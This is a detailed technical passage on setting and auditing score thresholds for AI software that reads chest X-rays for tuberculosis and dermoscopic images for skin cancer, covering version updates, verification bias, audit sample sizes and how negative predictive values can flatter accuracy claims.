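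The loss of sensitivity in people with HIV varies by product. In a meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues cite, sensitivity was 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV for both CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2, but Lunit's program showed no clear difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score must never delay or prevent laboratory testing that a person with HIV otherwise needs. For people with HIV who have symptoms, are seriously ill or have advanced disease, WHO recommends starting with a molecular test and a urine test together, so the software should not decide which of these patients get tested.

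Past tuberculosis mainly causes false alarms, because healed disease leaves scars and shrunken lung tissue that can resemble active infection. In a South African comparison of products, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged about 63 of every 100 people without active disease who had previously had tuberculosis (specificity 37.3%), compared with 13 of every 100 who had never had it (specificity 87.3%). The group with past tuberculosis included some people still on treatment, which may exaggerate the gap, but another study of two programs found a similar gap, about 60% against 22–24%.

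A higher threshold for people with scars would spare many of them a sputum test but would also miss some whose tuberculosis had returned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one or taking a medical history. Either could work better than a new threshold, but both require some of the skilled labour that the software was meant to save.

The effect of age is harder to isolate, partly because older people have had more time to catch tuberculosis and recover from it. A seven-country study found that a common threshold gave lower specificity in older adults. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, split their Vietnamese data by age, sex and medical history. With the older of two software versions, the area under the curve was 0.79 for men under 55 with no earlier tuberculosis and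 0.76 for older men with none, a difference well within the margin of error. For older men with earlier tuberculosis, it was 0.63. At least in this dataset, past disease made more difference than age.

### X-ray machines and software updates

There is less evidence on X-ray equipment. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, which covers South Africa and Lesotho, found that accuracy varied between X-ray systems. Chen and colleagues cite an early experiment in which the area under the curve fell from 0.85 on images from the same source as the training data to 0.71 on images from elsewhere. The new images came from different patients as well as different machines, so equipment may account for only part of the drop. A programme that replaces its X-ray machine can at least check whether the share of people above the threshold has risen sharply.

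Changing brands requires a new threshold. Among 12 commercial products tested on the same South African survey, sensitivity at a threshold score of 0.5 ranged from below 50% to 89.1%. A new version of the same brand can make the old threshold just as unsuitable, and the change is easier to overlook because the name stays the same.

Codlin and colleagues ran versions 3.1 and 3.9 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on the same X-rays of 2,708 people from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive molecular test. The median score rose from 0.35 with version 3.1 to 0.61 with version 3.9.

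| Version and threshold | Cases found | Unnecessary tests | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| New version, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| New version, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

A programme that installed the update but kept its old threshold would find 17 more cases, carry out 553 more unnecessary tests and increase its laboratory's workload by 36%. Some programmes might accept about 33 unnecessary tests per extra case, but this change would happen without anyone deciding on it. With the threshold reset to 0.480, the new version did about as well as the old one. The new version had a higher area under the curve (0.78 against 0.76), but the gain came mostly at sensitivities of 25–75%, which are too low for screening.

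Nearly all of these people had given sputum because a radiologist thought their X-ray looked abnormal. The data are therefore good for comparing two versions, but Codlin and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show which threshold suits everyone who comes for screening.

The CAD4TB threshold needed for a given sensitivity has both risen and fallen between versions. In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a sensitivity of 82.8% corresponded to a score of 39 in version 5 and 47 in version 6. Version 7 then needed a lower threshold. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found that a threshold of 60 gave 92% sensitivity with version 6, and warned that it might not do the same with version 7.

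A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise because more people with tuberculosis go home untested, and the laboratory's lighter workload could be mistaken for an improvement. When scores rise, samples pile up in the laboratory and somebody complains within days.

*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) calls for caution from users and regulation by authorities. Chen and colleagues advise programmes to lock the version they have tested, run any new version alongside it before switching, and keep the option of going back. Codlin and colleagues want developers to disclose which updates change how the software analyses images. This would save programmes a lot of work, because an update that only changes the screen layout does not require recalibration.

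### How a programme in Manila set its threshold

Médecins Sans Frontières and its research centre, Epicentre, used a cheaper method than WHO's to find a local threshold in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started with a threshold that staff would accept and adjusted it as results came in. A truck with an X-ray machine visited different neighbourhoods about three times a week, and version 7 of CAD4TB scored the images. People gave sputum for testing if they scored above the threshold or reported symptoms such as a long cough. Radiologists could also refer people with low scores.

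Before the software was introduced, radiologists on site read the X-rays. From May to October 2022, they sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a molecular test. The team later ran the same 641 images through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold there would have referred the same number of people. The team chose a lower threshold of 25 as a precaution.

Matching the radiologists' number of referrals made the software easier for staff to accept. Carnimeo and colleagues also expected it to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but equal numbers do not guarantee this, because two methods can each refer 224 people and disagree about which ones. The team also used no sputum results when it chose the starting threshold.

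The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. Slower results would have been a particular problem in Tondo, where people move around for work and staff might lose track of them. The team bought another testing machine and hired a technician, and later did both again.

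The team first adjusted the threshold after two weeks, when the software had flagged 33 of 88 people (37.5%). They raised it to 28 because that would have flagged only 29 people. A difference of four people is weak evidence about a population, but the limit was real and the team could easily change the threshold again.

In July 2023, the team adjusted the programme's threshold a second time, raising it from 28 to 32. Over nearly eight months at 28, the programme had screened 7,994 people, and 15.2% of those it flagged and tested had tuberculosis. Of 473 people tested with scores from 28 to 31, seven were positive (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 with scores from 32 to 35 (3.5%). The team calculated that a threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 cases.

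The programme's choice of threshold implies roughly how many unnecessary tests it would accept to find one more case. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 avoided about 56 unnecessary tests for each additional case missed, and the team accepted that. The manufacturer's recommended threshold, which Carnimeo and colleagues give as 60, would have avoided 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases, or about 17 unnecessary tests per missed case, and the team judged that unacceptable. Its limit was therefore somewhere between 17 and 56 unnecessary tests per case. Nobody seems to have stated this figure, and a programme with more laboratory capacity might reasonably have chosen a higher one.

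The researchers interviewed ten health workers and five other people involved in the programme. Some staff initially resisted a higher threshold, but the results by score helped persuade them. One put their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, because some images with low scores clearly showed something. Another wanted to be allowed to test people below the threshold but conceded that doing so would use up resources. Several accepted that any screening method misses some people, and expected those people to return if their symptoms persisted.

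That last expectation is optimistic, because participants in the same interviews described patients who soon move away, and 26% of the people found to have tuberculosis in the Philippines' 2016 national survey had no symptoms that could prompt them to return.

The programme had no good way to count the cases below its threshold. It had tested only 53 people in the band from 24 to 27, and one (1.9%) was positive. That rate was no lower than in the band just above, although a single case is weak evidence. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but calculated them almost entirely from people the software had already flagged, so the figures cannot include most of the cases it missed.

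After the second adjustment, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a relative drop of about 14%, although the team had predicted a loss of only 2% of cases. The difference could be due to chance, the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or the higher threshold may have missed more people than expected. The team lacked reliable data on HIV and diabetes, so it could not check whether one threshold worked as well for people with these conditions as for everyone else.

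Manila's method is a good way to keep a laboratory from being overwhelmed, and any programme could copy it using a spreadsheet. To measure the method's sensitivity, the Manila programme would also have needed to test a random sample of people with low scores.

### Should different groups have different thresholds?

If one threshold works badly for some groups, a programme could give each group its own. So far the gains look modest. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) found that setting thresholds by age and sex in Uganda raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Chen and colleagues describe a model that combined the score with age, sex, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis. It raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, but only in existing data, and nobody has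 yet tested a fixed version elsewhere.

Better data also cannot resolve a conflict over fairness between men and women. If ill women tend to score lower than ill men, a programme cannot have both the same threshold and the same miss rate for the two sexes. In one study of CAD4TB, the software missed 2% of men with tuberculosis and 12% of women with it. A programme could lower the threshold for women until it missed only 2% of them too, but some women would then be treated differently from men with the same score.

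The rule from the previous section, to test everyone whose risk is above a chosen cut-off, does not guarantee equal miss rates either. Suppose a man and a woman both score 60, but he has scars from old tuberculosis. If the scars account for much of his score, his risk is lower than hers, so the rule requires a higher score threshold for people with scars. The programme would then miss more of the people with scars whose disease had returned. To reduce that miss rate, it would have to test people with scars at a lower risk than anyone else.

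Chen and colleagues judge equity by whether each group's sensitivity and burden of unnecessary tests are clinically acceptable given the resources available, rather than by equal error rates, and they want the affected communities to help decide. This is more workable than demanding equality on every measure, but the acceptable levels need to be set as numbers before the programme starts. Otherwise a manager can declare the 88% for women good enough after seeing it.

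Separate thresholds would also need far more data. Two age bands, two sexes, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis make 16 groups. WHO asks for 138 confirmed cases, and finding that many in every group would mean screening and testing about 110,000 people at a prevalence of 2%, even if the cases were spread evenly across the groups. Few programmes could do that once, let alone after each software update. A simpler policy is to keep one threshold for most people, send people with HIV for laboratory testing whenever they need it, whatever their score, and have someone look at the old X-rays of people who have had tuberculosis.

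## Missed patients whom nobody tests

To choose a threshold sensibly, a programme needs to know how many people with tuberculosis score below it. Most programmes do not know, because they give the sputum test only to people who score above it.

At a threshold of 50, the laboratory finds 85 of the invented cohort's 100 cases, and the other 15 are among the 8,430 people sent home. At the end of the year, the manager counts the confirmed cases and checks how many of them the software flagged. It flagged all 85, an apparent sensitivity of 100%. If the software had caught only 40 of the 100 cases, the manager would have counted 40 of 40, which is also 100%. The apparent sensitivity is the same for good and bad software because only flagged people can become confirmed cases.

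This is verification bias, the error in measured accuracy that arises when the confirmatory test goes mainly to people the first test flagged. It is harder to spot when some AI-negative people get tested for another reason. Suppose staff also test anyone with a long cough and find three of the 15 missed cases that way. Measured sensitivity is then 85 of 88, or 97%, which is believable and still wrong. (The Manila programme's figures of 96% and 97% had much the same origin.)

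Estimates of specificity, by contrast, are usually too low. Most healthy people with clear X-rays never give sputum, so an analysis of tested people leaves them out. This raises the proportion of healthy people in the analysis who had false alarms.

### How large the error can be

Mendelsohn, Mulenga and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for asymptomatic tuberculosis among adults with household exposure to pulmonary tuberculosis*, asked 979 South African adults for sputum regardless of their symptoms or X-ray results. People, not software, read the X-rays, but the bias works the same way. Of the 50 participants who had confirmed tuberculosis and an X-ray, 31 had an abnormal X-ray, a sensitivity of 62%.

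National surveys usually collect sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. That rule would have found 32 of the 50 cases. Since 31 of those 32 had abnormal X-rays, the sensitivity of X-ray would have appeared to be 97% (calculated here from the published counts).

Other studies show a similar gap. WHO's guidelines draw on a review that put the sensitivity of chest X-ray at 94.7%, mostly using surveys of this kind. When Mendelsohn and colleagues pooled ten studies that had tested everyone's sputum, they estimated it at 62.4%. Estimates in those ten studies ranged from 25% to 97%, and the participants included prisoners and miners, so verification bias may not explain the whole difference.

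### Uganda: 43,886 people without a sputum test

Sung and colleagues tested people with much lower X-ray scores than most programmes do. Between June 2022 and March 2024, staff in tents near health centres, markets and transit hubs around Kampala X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. Version 3.2 of qXR scored the images from 0 to 1. The team lowered the threshold from the manufacturer's recommended 0.5 to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly to use spare laboratory capacity for research.

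A total of 8,949 people scored 0.1 or more. Some were screened before the threshold was lowered and others could not produce sputum, so 7,219 had valid sputum results, of which 382 were positive. Among people scoring 0.9 or more, 23.7% tested positive. Between 0.1 and 0.2, 0.8% did, so the team was still finding cases at the lowest scores it tested.

The 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 were not asked for sputum. To calculate sensitivity, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, and supported this figure with data from a Ugandan study that tested everyone. They also tried values from 0.05% to 0.3%. The table adds a higher rate of 0.5%, which would mean 219 missed cases and a sensitivity of 382 ÷ (382 + 219), or about 64%.

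| Assumed share positive below 0.1 | Missed cases among 43,886 people | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 22 | 95% (arithmetic) |
| 0.1% | 44 | 89.9% (published) |
| 0.3% | 132 | 74.5% (published) |
| 0.5% | 219 | 64% (arithmetic) |

The published figures use only the 45,758 people screened after the threshold reached 0.1. Using all 52,835 people is simpler and changes the results little, giving 89.7% and 74.3% for the same two rows.

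An assumption of 0.5% is probably too high, because only 0.8% were positive in the band just above and the share should be even lower at lower scores. It is harder to dismiss 0.3%, the estimated prevalence for Uganda as a whole. People with low scores should be healthier than average, but the team picked neighbourhoods where it expected a lot of tuberculosis, and the confirmed cases alone came to 0.7% of everyone screened. Sung and colleagues say that a threshold near 0.1 could meet WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity, but that depends on how many of the untested people had tuberculosis.

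The assumed number of missed patients hardly affects specificity. It was 83.6% under the main assumption and 83.5% when 0.3% of people scoring below 0.1 were assumed positive, because nearly everyone in that group is healthy either way. Earlier evaluations of qXR version 3 had reported specificities of 62% or lower at 90% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues say those figures were lower because the evaluations left out people without a sputum result.

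Comparisons between thresholds also hold up, provided that both are above 0.1. Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds at the scores where about 2% of each group would test positive, or 50 tests per case:

| Group | Threshold |
|---|---:|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

Compared with a single threshold of 0.65, these separate thresholds raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%. If 0.3% of the people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis, the figures would be 62.2% and 63.8%. Both sensitivities would fall by about 13 percentage points, but the separate thresholds would still lead by nearly two points because both strategies miss the same untested cases. A programme could therefore use data like these to choose between two thresholds, but not to tell the public what share of cases it finds.

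### Lesotho: six ways to count the untested

Lesotho's 2019 national survey had a larger gap. Staff asked for sputum only if a person had symptoms or a clinician in the field thought the X-ray looked abnormal. Of the 17,070 people in the analysis, 5,214 had a clear result, and 142 of those had tuberculosis. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) scored the X-rays with CAD4TB version 7. They analysed the data in six ways, which differed in how they handled the 11,856 people without a clear result.

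Most of those 11,856 had not qualified for a sputum test, but 679 had qualified and still lacked a clear result. Two of the methods fill in the missing results by multiple imputation, in which a model repeatedly predicts each one from facts such as age, symptoms and score. Another method, latent class analysis, treats every test as an imperfect indicator of who is ill.

| Treatment of people without a result | Prevalence | Sensitivity at a score of 13 | Specificity at 13 |
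|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave them all out | 2.72% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them all as healthy | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Count those who did not qualify as healthy, leave out the rest | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Count those who did not qualify as healthy, impute the rest | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Impute them all | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Latent class analysis | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

The highest prevalence comes from dividing 142 cases by the 5,214 people with results, who had mostly given sputum because they seemed more likely to be ill. It is therefore not a credible estimate of national prevalence, and the other five methods agree fairly well. The differences in sensitivity are more worrying because, at the same threshold, the software finds either nine in ten cases or about eight in ten, depending on which method analysts choose.

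Vanobberghen and colleagues prefer to count everyone without a result as healthy, and call this assumption robust. They argue that imputing results for everyone overestimates the number of cases, because people who never qualified for a test differ from those who did. Their best estimate is that the survey missed only about five cases among people with no symptoms and a normal X-ray, which would lower sensitivity by at most 4%.

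That estimate assumes the field clinicians recognised 94.7% of cases in people without symptoms, the same as in people with them. But Mendelsohn and colleagues found that X-rays looked abnormal in 56% of cases without symptoms and 89% of cases with them. In Lesotho, 78 of the 142 confirmed cases had no symptoms. If the clinicians had recognised only 56% of the cases without symptoms, they would have overlooked about 61 more, and if all 61 scored below 13, the software's sensitivity would be 63%.

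This calculation illustrates a bad case and isn't meant as a rival estimate. The clinicians had instructions to call doubtful X-rays abnormal, so they probably missed fewer than it assumes, and some of the 61 would have scored above 13 anyway. But the survey has no data that could rule this case out.

### When the confirmatory test misses cases too

Testing one sputum sample from everybody would not show for certain who has tuberculosis either. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024) followed 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. They asked each person to cough up one sputum sample unaided, then two or three more after inhaling a salt-water mist that helps bring up sputum.

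Testing all the samples, including the extra ones, identified 23 people with tuberculosis. The routine test, a single molecular test on the unaided sample, found only seven of them. Four in ten participants could not produce an unaided sample. The molecular test can also miss bacteria that grow in culture. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that in Lesotho, 36% of people with culture-proven tuberculosis had a negative molecular result.

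A confirmatory test that misses cases makes some correct flags look like false alarms. Macpherson and colleagues ran three programs on the first X-rays. Among people who scored above the usual threshold but had no diagnosis from the routine test, 30–35% later turned out to have tuberculosis, either through extra samples or during the next few years. Nearly all the others had had tuberculosis before.

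Counting only the cases that the routine test finds can make the software look more sensitive than it is. At its recommended threshold, qXR flagged 72% of those cases but only 57% of all 23. CAD4TB and Lunit's program each flagged about the same share of both groups, and the routine test found only seven cases, so a single patient changes that percentage by 14 points. These participants were also heavily exposed and often had no symptoms, so a routine test would probably find a larger share of cases among coughing patients at a clinic.

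### Why a high negative predictive value is little comfort

A programme that cannot measure sensitivity may report its negative predictive value instead. That value is high mostly because the disease is rare, as in the invented cohort, where it was 99.8%.

Negative predictive value changes little even when many more cases are missed. Below a score of 0.1, it is 100% minus the assumed share of positives. Across the last three rows of the Uganda table, it falls from 99.9% to 99.5% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 64%. A contract that required a negative predictive value of "at least 99%" would accept all three. In the cohort, finding 95 cases instead of 85 at the same specificity raises the value from 99.82% to 99.94%.

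The negative predictive value is useful to an AI-negative person because it gives her chance of having tuberculosis, which is about 1 in 560 in the cohort. The programme needs to multiply that chance by the 8,430 people it sent home, which gives 15 missed cases to compare with the 85 it found.

### How many AI-negative people to test

The programme can learn that chance by giving the confirmatory test to a sample of AI-negative people, but it needs a large sample because missed cases are rare. Let q be the share of AI-negative people who have the disease. If staff test n of them at random, the chance of finding no case is

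(1 − q)ⁿ.

If an audit tests n AI-negative people and finds no cases, the 95% upper limit for q, the proportion of AI-negative people who have the disease, is the value at which the chance of finding no cases is 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, often called the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 AI-negative people have the disease, a programme must therefore test about 3,000 of them and find no cases.

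Smaller audits can be falsely reassuring. In the cohort, q is 15/8,430, or 0.18%, so an audit of 500 people would find no missed cases about 41% of the time. Even then, the upper limit on q would be 3/500, or 0.6%, which in 8,430 people allows for about 51 missed cases and a sensitivity as low as 63%. An audit of 3,000 would find about five of the 15 missed cases and would almost always find at least one.

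These calculations assume a perfect confirmatory test. If the test detects a fraction t of cases, the limit rises to 3/(n × t). With the routine test in Khayelitsha, which found seven of 23 cases, an audit of 3,000 people that found no cases would rule out only a share above about 1 in 300. Collecting several samples from each person could be a better use of money than testing more people once.

In Uganda, testing a random sample of 3,000 people who scored below 0.1 would have added about 40% to the 7,219 tests with valid results. It would have found about three positives if 0.1% of that group were positive, and about nine if 0.3% were. The chance of finding seven or more would have been about 3% in the first case and roughly 80% in the second. The sample would probably have shown whether the main assumption was too optimistic, though it would not have given a precise estimate of sensitivity.

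An audit that tests 3,000 AI-negative people at random finds about one case per 600 tests, whereas lowering the cohort's threshold from 50 to 30 finds one per 249. If the only aim were to find cases this month, the audit would waste test kits. But a real programme can learn how many cases score between 30 and 50 only by testing people in that range, and the result helps set the threshold for everyone screened later.

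### Where to look for missed cases

A simple random sample is the easiest design to defend, because every AI-negative person has the same chance of selection. But most of the tests go to people with very low scores. Chen and colleagues recommend testing either everyone or a sample in which each AI-negative person has a known chance of selection, with weights to correct for unequal chances. Using unequal chances lets a programme test more people near the threshold. If staff test one person in five in a score band, each case they find there counts as five.

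In the cohort, ten of the 15 missed cases are among the 2,485 people who scored from 30 to 49, and the other five are among the 5,945 who scored below 30. Testing a simple random sample of 1,000 people finds 1.8 cases on average, and the resulting estimate of total missed cases is typically off by about 11. Splitting the 1,000 tests equally between the two bands finds 2.4 cases on average, with a typical error of about 10. Putting 800 tests into the upper band finds 3.4 but raises the typical error to 13, because only 200 tests are left for the lower band and each case found there counts as about 30 in the estimate.

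It is therefore worth testing patients who score near the threshold at a moderately higher rate than those further below it. A much higher rate finds more missed patients but gives a worse estimate of how many there are. None of these designs is precise when the true number of missed patients is 15. Testing nobody in the lowest band would be a mistake, because that band is likely to include people whose disease does not show on the X-ray.

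A cheaper audit, in which a reader rechecks a sample of AI-negative images, has the same problem. The reader can find signs of disease that the software missed, but not disease that doesn't show on the image, as in the confirmed cases from rural South Africa whose X-rays looked normal even to an expert.

Registry linkage avoids extra tests by matching the list of people screened against official records of tuberculosis diagnoses and counting the AI-negative people who appear there. *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs* (Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues, 2018) used notified cases in this way to judge software scores for 38,961 people from a mobile screening programme, 87 of whom had a tuberculosis diagnosis. Few programmes could afford to give that many people a sputum test.

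But a registry contains only people who were diagnosed. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of people with tuberculosis worldwide went undiagnosed or untreated in 2023. They also cite models in which half of people with asymptomatic tuberculosis recover without ever developing symptoms. A low score may make a later diagnosis less likely if it leads a patient or her doctor to believe that her cough isn't serious.

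The household study gives an idea of the delay. Over a median of 4.6 years, Macpherson and colleagues recorded 38 further cases, half of them more than two years after the first X-ray. Provincial health records revealed 21 of the 38 cases and gave outcomes for 97% of participants. The team also invited everyone back for new sputum tests after two to three years, but rescreened only 64%.

Not every case diagnosed later was missed at the first X-ray. All 38 people had several sputum tests at the start that did not lead to a diagnosis, and their first X-ray scores predicted the later illness only weakly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.60 to 0.65. Many had probably caught tuberculosis, or become ill from an old infection, after the X-ray. A programme must therefore choose how long to keep counting later diagnoses as misses. Counting for only six months will overlook slow cases, while counting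 for five years will include new disease among the software's errors. Skin-cancer pathways that discharge patients must make the same choice.

| Method | Delay | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Days to weeks | About 3,000 tests to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases the sputum test misses |
| Weighted sample | Days to weeks | Somewhat fewer tests, but careful records of who could be selected | The same, plus unstable estimates if the weights are very unequal |
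| Registry linkage | Months to years | Matching records, which is cheap if people have a common identity number | People never diagnosed, and new disease |
| Later diagnoses at the clinic | Months to years | Little if staff wait for patients to return, a lot if they trace everyone | People who recover, die, move or go elsewhere, and new disease |

For tuberculosis, a programme should probably start by testing a sample of AI-negative people that moderately over-represents those with scores near the threshold, and add registry linkage where the records are good enough. It also needs to decide beforehand what results would make it lower the threshold or stop. After a software update, it cannot assume that the old audit still applies.

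Small clinics could pool their audits. If ten clinics each tested 300 AI-negative people and none of the 3,000 had tuberculosis, the upper limit on the average share of missed cases would be about 1 in 1,000. The pooled result would be much less informative about any one clinic. If 0.5% of AI-negative people at one clinic had tuberculosis, five times that limit, its 300 tests would still find no cases about one time in five.

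## Software that discharges patients: skin lesions and diabetic eye disease

Patients whom the NHS refers urgently for suspected skin cancer have usually noticed a mole or sore themselves, and a family doctor has agreed that it looks worrying, whereas most people who attend tuberculosis screening feel well. About 6% of these urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. The rest take up appointments in dermatology clinics, so hospitals have a strong reason to discharge some of these patients before a specialist sees them.

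Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas date the first autonomous use of such software in this pathway to December 2024. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM went live across all 18 NHS trusts in South East England in October 2026.

### How DERM reaches a decision

A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that sits against the skin. DERM checks that the picture is a dermoscopic image, then that it is not too dark or blurred. If a check fails, staff can retake the picture. If they cannot get a usable one, a dermatologist reviews the patient. At 11 NHS sites in 2022–23, according to Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2025), staff could not capture a dermoscopic image in 1.1% of cases, and technical faults such as lost connections stopped another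 3.9%. These failures take up a dermatologist's time but should not cause a missed cancer.

If the image passes, DERM labels the lesion as one of three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma), a pre-cancer, an atypical mole or benign. Each cancer and pre-cancer has its own sensitivity setting, and when a lesion crosses several thresholds, DERM reports the most dangerous condition. DERM still labels a lesion that is probably harmless "possible melanoma" if it crosses the melanoma threshold. "Benign" means that the lesion fell below every threshold, and a patient can be discharged only if all her lesions are labelled benign.

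DERM's default settings are designed for a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads. A hospital can agree different settings with the company. DERM uses only the picture, not the patient's age, medical history or any recent change in the mole, although such a change is often why the patient went to the doctor.

Staff do not use DERM for patients under 18 or for lesions that are ulcerated, too big for the lens, hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, or already biopsied. They also exclude lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. The exclusion protects these patients from an untested decision but keeps many of them off the faster route. DERM does not check for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma, although it may flag one because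 it resembles something else.

### Two hospitals and two software versions

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The software assessed 10,925 of them, so about a quarter of patients did not benefit from the automation. Most of these patients had lesions the software could not assess or ran into technical problems.

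The hospitals switched from version A to version B in April 2022. The table combines their results for lesions with a final diagnosis.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Melanomas labelled as melanoma | 165 of 173 | 76 of 76 |
| Benign lesions labelled benign | 48% | 73% |
| Cancers and pre-cancers labelled as anything but benign | 94% | 88% |
| Cases marked for discharge, Birmingham | 27% | 41% |
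| Cases marked for discharge, West Suffolk | 18% | 25% |

Version B looks better on the first two rows, and it referred every confirmed cancer. The figure in the third row fell because version B labelled 123 of 770 pre-cancers and atypical moles (16%) as benign. That may be a sensible trade-off, since most such lesions never become dangerous, but it means that some of the additional discharges were people the pathway was supposed to refer. Version B missed none of the 76 melanomas, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 4%.

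A dermatologist working with the company reviewed every case marked for discharge, and this second read led to the discovery of 12 cancers among version A's cases and none among version B's. The reviewer worked from smartphone pictures, so both the software and the reviewer could have missed a melanoma that looked harmless in the photograph. Thomas and colleagues also searched for patients who came back with cancer in a lesion the hospital had discharged, and counted a return within six months as a miss. They found no such returns for either version. Six months is short for a slow-growing cancer, and the search might have missed patients whose doctors sent them to another hospital.

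Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, paid for the evaluation and took part in its design, analysis and writing. The company employed three of the six authors, and the other three were its clinical advisers.

### The company's results up to 2025

The largest set of results comes entirely from DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all affiliated with the company, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a final diagnosis.

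| | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| All melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% |
| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 98.1% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% |
| Pre-cancers | 2,651 | 94.6% |

These figures imply that the software missed about 59 melanomas, about 20 of them invasive. The sample is large enough to show that DERM met its targets among lesions with a known outcome. Another 26,183 lesions had no known outcome, so any melanomas missed among them are not counted. If one in 1,000 of these lesions was a melanoma that DERM had called benign, sensitivity would fall to 95.6%, which is still above the target. At one in 200, it would fall to about 91%.

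McLauchlan and colleagues say they avoided verification bias because a dermatologist gave every lesion a second read. The second read reduces the bias, but their specificity figures suggest it cannot remove it. DERM called 87.1% of lesions benign when a dermatologist had judged them benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy and then proved harmless. The software and the dermatologists therefore tend to flag the same lesions. They may well miss some of the same cancers too, and the data would count those as benign.

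The figure was lower in research, where three prospective studies pooled by Skin Analytics gave a sensitivity for melanoma of 87.2%, with a margin of error from 80.6% to 92.8%. Different definitions of an error may explain part of the gap. In practice, a melanoma that DERM labels as another cancer still reaches a dermatologist, but a study of diagnosis can count it as an error. Sensitivity also depends on the lens. In one of the three studies, among patients having a biopsy, DERM found 97.5% of cancers with one dermoscope and 93.4% with another, using the same model of phone.

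That difference is a reason for caution about DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics (2026) launched in June for smartphones without a dermoscope. The company's announcement cites six years of NHS use, but that use relied on dermoscopic images. A pharmacy that uses DERM Zero on its customers would change both the type of image and the mix of patients, so it would need results from its own setting.

### Testing the 99.8% claim

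Publicity for DERM tends to omit sensitivity and specificity. MedicalBrief reports 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists, and Chelsea and Westminster Hospital reports 99.96% for ruling out melanoma. These figures are usually negative predictive values, which are high whenever the disease is rare.

In West Suffolk, version A left 428 lesions without a melanoma label, and 427 of those were not melanomas, giving a negative predictive value of 99.8%. The value was high partly because melanomas were rare. Only 33 of the 709 lesions in that group were melanomas, so a rule that called none of them melanoma would have had a negative predictive value of 95.3%. If the software had missed four melanomas instead of one, its negative predictive value would still have been 99.1%, but its sensitivity would have fallen from 97% to 88%.

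The comparison with dermatologists probably comes from a report that the consultancy Edge Health wrote for NHS England. According to Skin Analytics, Edge Health analysed 33,693 lesions that DERM had assessed and took the dermatologists' performance from a review of published studies. Only 835 of the DERM lesions (2.5%) were melanomas, so ruling out melanoma in every case would have been 97.5% accurate. Melanoma may have been much more or much less common in the published studies. The table uses invented accuracy figures to show how much this could affect the comparison.

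| Melanoma prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 95% | 60% | 99.8% |
| 12% | 95% | 60% | 98.9% |
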